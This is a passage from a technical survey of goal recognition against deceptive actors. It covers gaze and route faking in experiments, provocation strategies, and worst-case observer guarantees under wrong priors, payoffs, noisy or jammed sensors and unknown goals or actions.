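When players faked their gaze, adding uncorrected gaze to movement lowered the probability assigned to their true goal from 40 to 30 percent. The correction raised it to 41 percent, about the same as using movement alone. For honest players, the correction did not lower this probability when the recognizer used both gaze and movement, but it cut the probability from 62 to 43 percent when the recognizer used gaze alone.

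Gaze helped the recognizer identify the right goal earlier. During the first fifth of a journey, the recognizers that used gaze outperformed recognition from movement alone in all three rounds. In the third round, the uncorrected version did as well as the corrected one at this stage. Le and colleagues suggest this is because most players only began to alter their gaze later.

Gaze was most useful, relative to movement, when players were faking their routes but not their gaze. Le and colleagues also score each recognizer from 0 to 1 on how well its probabilities separate true goals from decoys. In the second round, uncorrected gaze scored 0.42 and movement 0.32. Once players knew about the use of their gaze, its score dropped to 0.23. (The fixed order makes this comparison less clean, since everyone had already practised on 20 maps by the third round.)

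### Forty people playing Ticket to Ride

The second experiment used the board game Ticket to Ride, in which players hold secret tickets naming pairs of cities and claim train routes to connect them. A player who guesses the opponent's tickets can block the routes. Le and colleagues ran their recognizer on recordings of 40 players in 20 pairs from Newn, Allison and colleagues (2018), in *Looks can be deceiving*. Some players knew that the opponent could see their gaze on the screen, while others did not. The average probabilities for the routes that players went on to claim were:

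| Evidence used | Players unaware of the display | Players aware of the display |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 20% | 12% |
| Both, uncorrected | 49% | 45% |
| Both, corrected | 54% | 59% |

Gaze made a large difference here, and the correction added to it. The correction raised the 0-to-1 score from 0.46 to 0.74 for unaware players and from 0.31 to 0.95 for aware ones. The gain for unaware players was too small to rule out chance, but the correction didn't make their plans harder to recognize.

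The corrected recognizer therefore did better against people who were trying to mislead their opponents than against people who weren't. The aware players' deception apparently followed a pattern, and the correction happened to fit it.

Le and colleagues think gaze helped more in this game because it is harder to play without looking. On the grid, a player can remember where the goal is after one glance, but someone planning several routes across a map of North America has to keep checking them. Players who faked their gaze by looking away from their routes would presumably play worse, unlike in hide-and-seek. Neither study reports whether players who hid their gaze won fewer points, which would give an estimate of this effect.

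### If players knew the correction

Aware players knew that someone could see or use their gaze, but they were not playing against the correction, which Le and colleagues applied to the recordings afterwards. A player who knew the formula could exploit it. In the decoy example, they would only have to swap the two times, looking at the real goal for 450 milliseconds and at the decoy for 300. The corrected gaze probability for the real goal would then be 1 percent. This would be easier than the usual deception, because the player could look at the real goal for as long as they needed to plan.

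A recognizer that anticipated this would have to trust long looks again, which would restart the cycle of trust and distrust. At equilibrium, the observer can ignore gaze that people can fake without lowering their payoff.

That advice is cautious against people who aren't controlling their gaze. With Hausfeld and colleagues' recordings, seekers were right 51 percent of the time, twice the equilibrium rate. A model of people's habits can do better than an equilibrium strategy while the habits last, but in hide-and-seek they disappeared as soon as hiders knew that the seeker was watching. An observer who meets the same people repeatedly could include a gaze model among its rules for no-regret learning, so that it relies on the model less when people adapt. A one-time observer can't adjust in this way, so it gives up part of the equilibrium strategy's guarantee if it trusts the model.

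### Choosing a provocation

An observer who can affect the actor's situation can provoke revealing behaviour instead of waiting for it. *Provoking Opponents to Facilitate the Recognition of their Intentions* (Bisson, Kabanza and colleagues, 2011) describes a program for video games that provokes an opponent and learns from the response. Its plan library specifies how an opponent following each plan reacts to certain events, some of which the program can cause.

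Before causing one, the program simulates the opponent's possible responses and works out what it would believe after each. It measures its uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_g P(g)\,\log_2 P(g)$$

which is 1 when two plans are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The best provocation is the one with the largest expected drop in entropy, after an adjustment for the number of explanations still possible. The program acts only if its current uncertainty and the expected drop both exceed chosen thresholds.

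Bisson (2012), in *La reconnaissance de plan des adversaires*, gives the example of enemy troops who stop outside the only entrance to the observer's base. They may be waiting for reinforcements before they attack, or they may only want to keep the observer's units inside. Suppose that both plans are equally likely and that the observer is considering two provocations. The percentages are invented:

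| Provocation | Response | If the plan is to attack | If the plan is to blockade | Expected entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack briefly, then retreat | Troops pursue | 90% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Send out a scout | Troops shoot at it | 90% | 90% | 1 |

The observer would learn nothing from the scout, because both types of opponent would respond the same way. If the opponent pursued after the retreat, the observer's estimate of the probability of an attack would rise from 50 to 82 percent. If the opponent did not pursue, it would fall to 11 percent.

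### Tests against a scripted opponent

Bisson and colleagues tested the method in an artificial domain with five behaviours that begin very similarly. A scripted opponent followed two of them and chose at random among the actions they allowed. Across 500 scenarios, PHATT, a passive recognizer by Geib and Goldman, assigned the correct goal an average probability of 0.762. The program with provocations assigned it 0.946 and recognized the goal earlier by about 20 percent of the plan's length.

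Bisson's later tests used behaviours from real-time strategy games and varied the number of plans the opponent followed at once. With two plans, provocation raised the final probability of the correct goal from 0.397 to 0.682. With four plans, only about 32 percent of the program's top-ranked goals were correct, with or without provocation. Random provocations were generally better than none but worse than those chosen by entropy.

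Provocation made recognition slightly worse early in the two-plan scenarios. A response can lower entropy by leading the recognizer to assign a high probability to the wrong plan, so the method depends on the recognizer being roughly right to begin with.

The opponent in these tests always responded as the library predicted. Bisson acknowledges that the method assumes an opponent that doesn't know it is being provoked, and that a real opponent might respond ambiguously on purpose or provoke the observer in turn.

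### Responses that are expensive to suppress

Another of Bisson's examples shows how easily an opponent could do this. Enemy units attack a base and then retreat across a bridge, perhaps to lure the defenders into an ambush. The observer sends one unit after them to see whether anyone attacks it. An opponent who understands the test can let that unit pass and save the ambush for the main force, giving up only one easy target. A safe crossing is therefore weak evidence that there is no trap.

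The troops at the entrance have a similar option. Blockaders can't pursue without opening the way out, so pursuit looks like reliable evidence of an attack. But if attackers lose nothing by staying and gain by passing for blockaders, they will always stay. The observer then never sees a pursuit and learns nothing from its absence. A better provocation would threaten the reinforcements. Attackers who ignored the threat would lose the force they were waiting for, and blockaders who pretended to care about it would have to leave the entrance.

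The feint game puts a limit on what a provocation is worth. Suppose that each plan has its own natural response, and that giving the other response costs the opponent $c$, which the observer gains. Without a provocation, the observer guesses and earns 1/2. With one that costs it $k$, it earns

$$\frac{1+c}{2} - k$$

so provoking is worthwhile only if $k$ is less than $c/2$. If the opponent can suppress its response for free, any provocation that costs the observer something is a waste. The entropy rule doesn't include $c$, so it would rate the provocation just as highly in that case.

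The rule in the experiments doesn't include $k$ either, although Bisson suggests adding the cost of carrying out the provocation. Other work on active goal recognition, in which the observer acts to get better evidence, does weigh such costs. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) has an observer balance information gathering, such as moving a camera, against its other tasks. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the observer acts to reduce its uncertainty when it can see only part of what happens. A better camera angle can help even if the actor could change its response to a provocation without losing anything, as long as the actor doesn't also change its route to mislead the camera.

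## What the observer is still guaranteed when the model is wrong

A guarantee covers every actor the model allows, but it depends on the observer's assumptions about the prior, the payoffs, the goals, the possible moves and the accuracy of the sensors. In practice, the observer has to estimate these. Some errors lower the guarantee by a small, predictable amount, while others eliminate it.

### A wrong prior

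Take the feint game with $c = 0.2$, but let the actor want the left goal with probability 0.6 and the right goal with probability 0.4. The observer may now treat the two moves differently. Let it guess left with probability $x$ after a move to the left, and right with probability $y$ after a move to the right. Each type of actor chooses whichever move is worse for the observer, so the guarantees against the two types are

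$$V_{\text{left}} = \min(x,\; 1-y+c), \qquad V_{\text{right}} = \min(y,\; 1-x+c)$$

In each pair, the first number is the observer's payoff from an honest move and the second its payoff from a feint.

Since $V_{\text{left}}$ is at most $x$ and $V_{\text{right}}$ is at most $1-x+c$, the two can't add up to more than 1.2. The observer wants $0.6\,V_{\text{left}} + 0.4\,V_{\text{right}}$ to be as large as possible, so it gives the likelier goal the maximum of 1, which leaves 0.2 for the other. It does this with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.2$: it always guesses left after a move to the left, and guesses left 80 percent of the time even after a move to the right. On average it secures

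$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

No strategy guarantees more. An actor who always moves left reveals nothing, and the observer's best reply, guessing left, then earns exactly 0.68.

If the true goal is the right one, this strategy secures only 0.2. An observer who follows every move with probability 0.6 has $x = y = 0.6$, so both guarantees are $\min(0.6,\; 1-0.6+0.2) = 0.6$. This observer gives up 0.08 on average if the prior is correct, but the guarantee no longer depends on the prior.

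The same calculation works for any fixed strategy and any list of goals. Each type picks its own best reply, so the overall guarantee is the sum of the guarantees per type, weighted by the prior. If the prior is $P$ but the true probabilities are $P'$, some probability moves from one set of goals to another. The amount that moves is half the total change, and it can't alter the guarantee by more than the gap between the best-protected type and the worst-protected one:

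$$|\text{change in guarantee}| \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_\theta |P'(\theta) - P(\theta)| \times (V_{\max} - V_{\min})$$

In the example the gap is 0.8. If the goals are really equally likely, both probabilities are off by 0.1, so the guarantee drops by $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$.

| True probability of left | Strategy tuned to 0.6 | Following the move 60% of the time | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
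| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The tuned strategy is never worse than the cautious one as long as the left-hand goal is at least as likely as the right-hand one. An observer who is sure of this ranking but not of the exact probabilities can therefore use the tuned strategy safely. An observer who doubts the ranking could use it only some of the time, but each point of average payoff gained this way lowers the guarantee against the right-hand goal by five points.

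If the goal is really drawn at random, the observer can estimate the prior from past cases. With 100 cases, the estimate is typically off by about five percentage points, which changes the tuned strategy's guarantee by 0.04. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) studies players who learn the distribution of types from data, and derives guarantees for samples of limited size.

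But many attackers choose their own targets. An attacker who values both goals equally can learn that the observer favours left, go right every time, and hold the observer to 0.2. Against such an attacker, the observer should maximize its lowest guarantee over the goals. In the linear program for the guarding game, this means replacing the weighted sum with a single unknown $t$ and requiring $t \le V(\theta, s_0)$ for every target.

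### Wrong payoffs

Suppose every payoff in the model is within $e$ of the true one. Payoffs of mixed strategies are averages, so they are within $e$ as well. If the observer plays the model's best strategy, its real guarantee is then at least the model's value minus $e$. The model's value may itself be too low, but by no more than $e$, since the strategy that is best in reality would lose at most $e$ in the model. The observer therefore secures at least

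$$v_{\text{true}} - 2e$$

The factor of two is sometimes necessary. If two options are worth 10 and 8, errors of 1 can make them look equal, and an observer who then picks the wrong one loses 2.

Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove a similar result for games that need not be zero-sum. If the payoffs of two games differ by at most $e$ and the players use an equilibrium of one game in the other, no player could gain more than $2e$ by changing strategy. The paper considers games whose payoffs are estimated from a noisy simulator, and one of its tools, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of runs needed. For a zero-sum table with ten strategies per side and payoffs between 0 and 1, about 1,660 runs of each combination put all 100 estimates within 0.05 of the truth with a probability of at least 95 percent, in which case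 the observer loses at most 0.1.

The actual loss is often smaller than the bound. For example, an observer may believe that a feint gives it a payoff of 0.2 when the true payoff is 0. It then follows the move 60 percent of the time and secures 0.4, whereas a coin toss would secure 0.5. It loses 0.1, while the bound allows 0.4. But $e$ covers the error in the payoff of a whole game, so if each step of a guarding game may be misvalued by 1, a ten-step route may be misvalued by 10.

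### An actor with other interests

The guarantee holds whatever the actor wants, but planning for an exact opponent can make the observer needlessly cautious.

Suppose feinting wastes the actor's time but doesn't help the observer. The observer earns 1 for a right guess, and the actor earns 1 for a wrong one, minus 0.2 if it feinted. An observer who plans for the worst tosses a coin and is right half the time, whatever the actor does. Suppose the observer instead commits to guessing the goal that the move suggests slightly less than 60 percent of the time, and the actor knows this. The actor then earns slightly more than 0.4 by moving honestly and slightly less than 0.4 by feinting, so it moves honestly and the observer is right almost 60 percent of the time. But if the actor doesn't actually mind feinting, it feints every time and the observer is right only about 40 percent of the time.

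Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, measure this trade-off for a player with a belief about how the opponent behaves. The missed opportunity is the most the player can fall short of its best possible payoff when the belief is correct, and the risk is the most it can fall short when the belief may be wrong. They illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't:

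| How the player chooses | Missed opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the belief completely | 0 | 2 |
| Trusts it half the time, otherwise tosses a coin | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always tosses a coin | 1 | 1 |

Li and colleagues prove that no strategy can bring the sum of the two below 2 in this game. The player with the coin has a risk of 1 because it always earns 0 but could have won 1 by knowing the opponent's choice.

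### Solutions that are only approximate

On large maps the observer has to use an approximate strategy, and exploitability measures how much guaranteed payoff it loses as a result. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines a strategy's exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game as the opponent's payoff from a best response to it, minus the opponent's payoff at equilibrium. For the observer, this is the value of the game minus the payoff its strategy guarantees.

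*Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) measures the exploitability of a pair of strategies by adding up what each side would earn with a best response to the other. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. In fictitious play, it equals the gap between the two bounds on the value of the game. After ten rounds of the small stopping game, that gap was 0.05, but the defender's own exploitability was only 0.017. On a large map, where the value of the game is unknown, the sum still gives an upper bound on the defender's own exploitability.

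A test against one attacker can miss this weakness. The detour formula came close to the equilibrium rule in the 10-by-10 grid test, but it guarantees at most 9 where the rule guarantees 11.4, so its exploitability is at least 2.4. Researchers who publish only such a test result leave out the worst-case figure, which a defender needs most.

Once the observer's strategy is fixed, finding the best response to it is a single-agent problem. For games too large to solve exactly, *Approximate exploitability* (2020) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to search for that response. The attacker may miss it, so its result is only a lower bound on how much the strategy can be exploited. A high bound proves that the strategy is weak, but poor training can produce a low bound even when the strategy is weak.

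The losses from an inexact solution and from wrong payoffs add up. If the observer's strategy has exploitability $x$ in a model whose payoffs are off by at most $e$, the observer still secures at least $v_{\text{true}} - 2e - x$ in the true game.

### Seeing the move through noise

*Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games* (Athanasakos and Perlaza, 2024) covers the case where the observer sometimes misreads a move. One player commits to a mixed strategy and draws a move from it. The observer knows that strategy and gets a noisy reading of the move before replying. At equilibrium, the observer earns at least the Nash value of the game without any observation, and at most what it would earn with a perfect view.

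In one of their examples, the observer's payoffs are:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Observer plays top | 8 | −6 |
| Observer plays bottom | −2 | 2 |

Without a reading, the value is 0.22. With a perfect view, the observer would answer left with top and right with bottom, so the opponent plays right and the observer earns 2. As the noise increases, the observer's payoff falls from 2 towards 0.22. In the other example, one of the opponent's moves is better for it whatever the observer does, so the observer can predict that move and a reading adds nothing.

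The feint game shows that noise can also be harmless. Return to equal priors, and let the sensor report the move correctly with probability $r$. If the observer follows the reading with probability $p$, its guess agrees with the actual move with probability

$$m = pr + (1-p)(1-r)$$

The observer earns $m$ against an honest actor and $1 - m + 0.2$ against a feint, so its guarantee is highest at $m = 0.6$, where the two payoffs are equal. It can achieve this with any sensor that is right at least 60 percent of the time. With a 60 percent sensor it follows every reading, while with a perfect sensor it deliberately goes against 40 percent of them. Below 60 percent, the guarantee equals the sensor's accuracy, $r$, and falls to that of a coin toss at 50 percent.

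The observer needs to know $r$. If it treats a sensor that is 80 percent accurate as perfect and follows 60 percent of the readings, $m$ and its guarantee are both 0.56.

An observer with limited attention also has to decide which sensors to read. In *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025) model an observer that reads the sensors most likely to resolve the uncertainty affecting its choice of action. If the opponent plays as expected and the observer's initial belief is right, the observer's loss compared with having a perfect view is at most $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\alpha$ is an upper bound on the uncertainty left after each reading, weighted by how much is at stake, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the next step's payoff relative to the current step's. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the loss is at most $20\alpha$.

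An opponent who departs from the expected strategy can push the observer's payoff below the value of the game with full information. In one example, the observer defends a line but checks only the attacker's vertical position, so the attacker can move sideways unnoticed. The observer doesn't discover its mistake because it never reads the sensor that would reveal it. Karabag and colleagues also describe an observer that is certain of the wrong starting state and whose only sensor gives the same reading in both states. It suffers the largest possible loss even though, by its own measure, it has no uncertainty left.

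### When knowing more makes a player worse off

In a zero-sum game, a better view can't lower the payoff the observer can guarantee, because the observer can ignore the new information and use any strategy it had before. The value of the game equals that guarantee, so it can't fall either. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, prove this for a broad class of games, including those with continuous observations and moves. The result applies only to an observer who uses the information well, and one who believes every move in the feint game would do better without seeing the moves.

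Outside zero-sum games, the value need not equal the guarantee, and information can hurt even players who use it perfectly. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example in which two players guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If both are right, each gets \$2, but if only one is right, that player gets \$6. When neither has seen the card, the second player always contradicts the first, so each earns \$3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each earns \$2.

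In that example both players learn something. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, discuss a case in which only one does, and it alone suffers. Two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Say that the price is 12 minus total output and production is free:

| | First firm's output | Second firm's output | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
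|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second firm can't see the first firm's output | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Second firm sees it before choosing | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

The first firm produces more because it knows the second will see this and cut back. The second firm would like to announce that it will ignore the first firm's output, but once the first has produced 6, producing 4 would earn the second only 8. A defender whose interests partly overlap with an attacker's could face the same problem, which might lower its equilibrium payoff but would not lower its worst-case guarantee.

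### A goal that isn't on the list

The errors discussed so far have been in the model's numbers or in its assumptions about what the actor wants. If the actor's true goal is missing from the model, no calculation within the model limits the observer's loss. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) points out that the standard definition of goal recognition assumes the true goal is on the observer's list of possible goals.

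On the three-goal grid, suppose the agent in E3 wants to reach E1, which isn't a listed goal. After it takes two steps left and arrives, the detour formula gives G1, in B1, a probability of 93 percent. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so it can give a wrong one a high probability. In the guarding game, the defender never protects an unlisted target, so it earns nothing for protection however long the attacker takes.

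*GRAIL* (2026), which trains a separate model of behaviour for each listed goal, names this as a limitation. Its suggestions for future work include detecting novel behaviour and generating new candidate goals during observation. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) develops a theory of how a predictor can detect that its list of hypotheses is wrong. Such a test works less well against an agent that is trying to pass it. The two steps left on the grid start a shortest route to G1, so the test would not flag them, and a strategic agent would look for such a route.

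A defender could also protect unlisted places occasionally. If, on the small graph where its guarantee was 12.5, it used a tenth of its choices to protect ten other places, picked at random, its guarantee for the listed targets would fall to 11.25. An attacker bound for one of the ten would lose an average of 0.1 per step. That added protection is too small to justify the lower guarantee unless the defender can narrow down which places to add.

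### Moves that the observer doesn't know about

Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, let the observer be unsure how an action works, such as whether lighting a gas burner requires pressing a spark button. With $K$ such uncertain details there are $2^K$ possible models, and their method recognizes goals without going through them all. But the observer still knows which actions exist, the true goal is still among the candidates, and the agent doesn't exploit the gaps in the observer's model.

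*Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2021) models an actor who exploits errors in the observer's model. It uses a hypergame, in which each side may have a different game in mind. A Bayesian game cannot include a move that one side has never thought of, because the possible types are common knowledge.

In the paper's example, a defender repeatedly chooses between two moves. One keeps the attacker away from its target. The other lets the attacker reach a position from which it can win, but only by using an action that the defender doesn't know it has. The defender therefore considers both moves safe. The attacker has to save its hidden action for that position, because if it used the action earlier, the defender would learn about it and never make the unsafe move again.

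Kulkarni and Fu prove that hidden actions never help an attacker who must win for certain in finitely many turns, but can help one who only needs to win with probability one. In the second case, the attacker can't force a win within any fixed number of turns, because the defender may happen to keep choosing a move that really is safe. But if the defender believes it can hold out forever and chooses at random between the moves it thinks are safe, it will eventually choose one that isn't, so the attacker wins with probability one.

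### Sensors that the actor can alter

An actor who can interfere with the sensors can defeat an observer who mistakes the interference for random failure. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (Kulkarni, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that queries sensors to find its way to a goal while an attacker jams some of them. The robot sees that a sensor has failed but thinks failures are random, so it expects a useful reading sooner or later. In a four-state example, the robot believes it will reach the goal with probability one, but the attacker prevents it from ever getting there by jamming the same sensor repeatedly.

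False readings can do similar harm. In the feint game with equal priors, suppose the actor can secretly make the sensor report the opposite direction. The actor then moves honestly and incurs no penalty, and an observer who follows 60 percent of its readings is right 40 percent of the time. An observer who knows that the actor can do this should ignore the sensor and toss a coin, which guarantees a 50 percent chance of being right.

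Limiting the interference restores part of the guarantee. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* allows for a sensor that gets a certain share of its readings wrong, but deliberate errors do more damage than random ones at the same rate. If the sensor errs at random one time in ten, the observer can still secure the full 0.6 by following 62.5 percent of its readings. If the errors come from an actor whose attempts to reverse a reading succeed one time in ten, the observer can secure at most 0.589, because the actor reverses readings of its honest moves but not of its feints.
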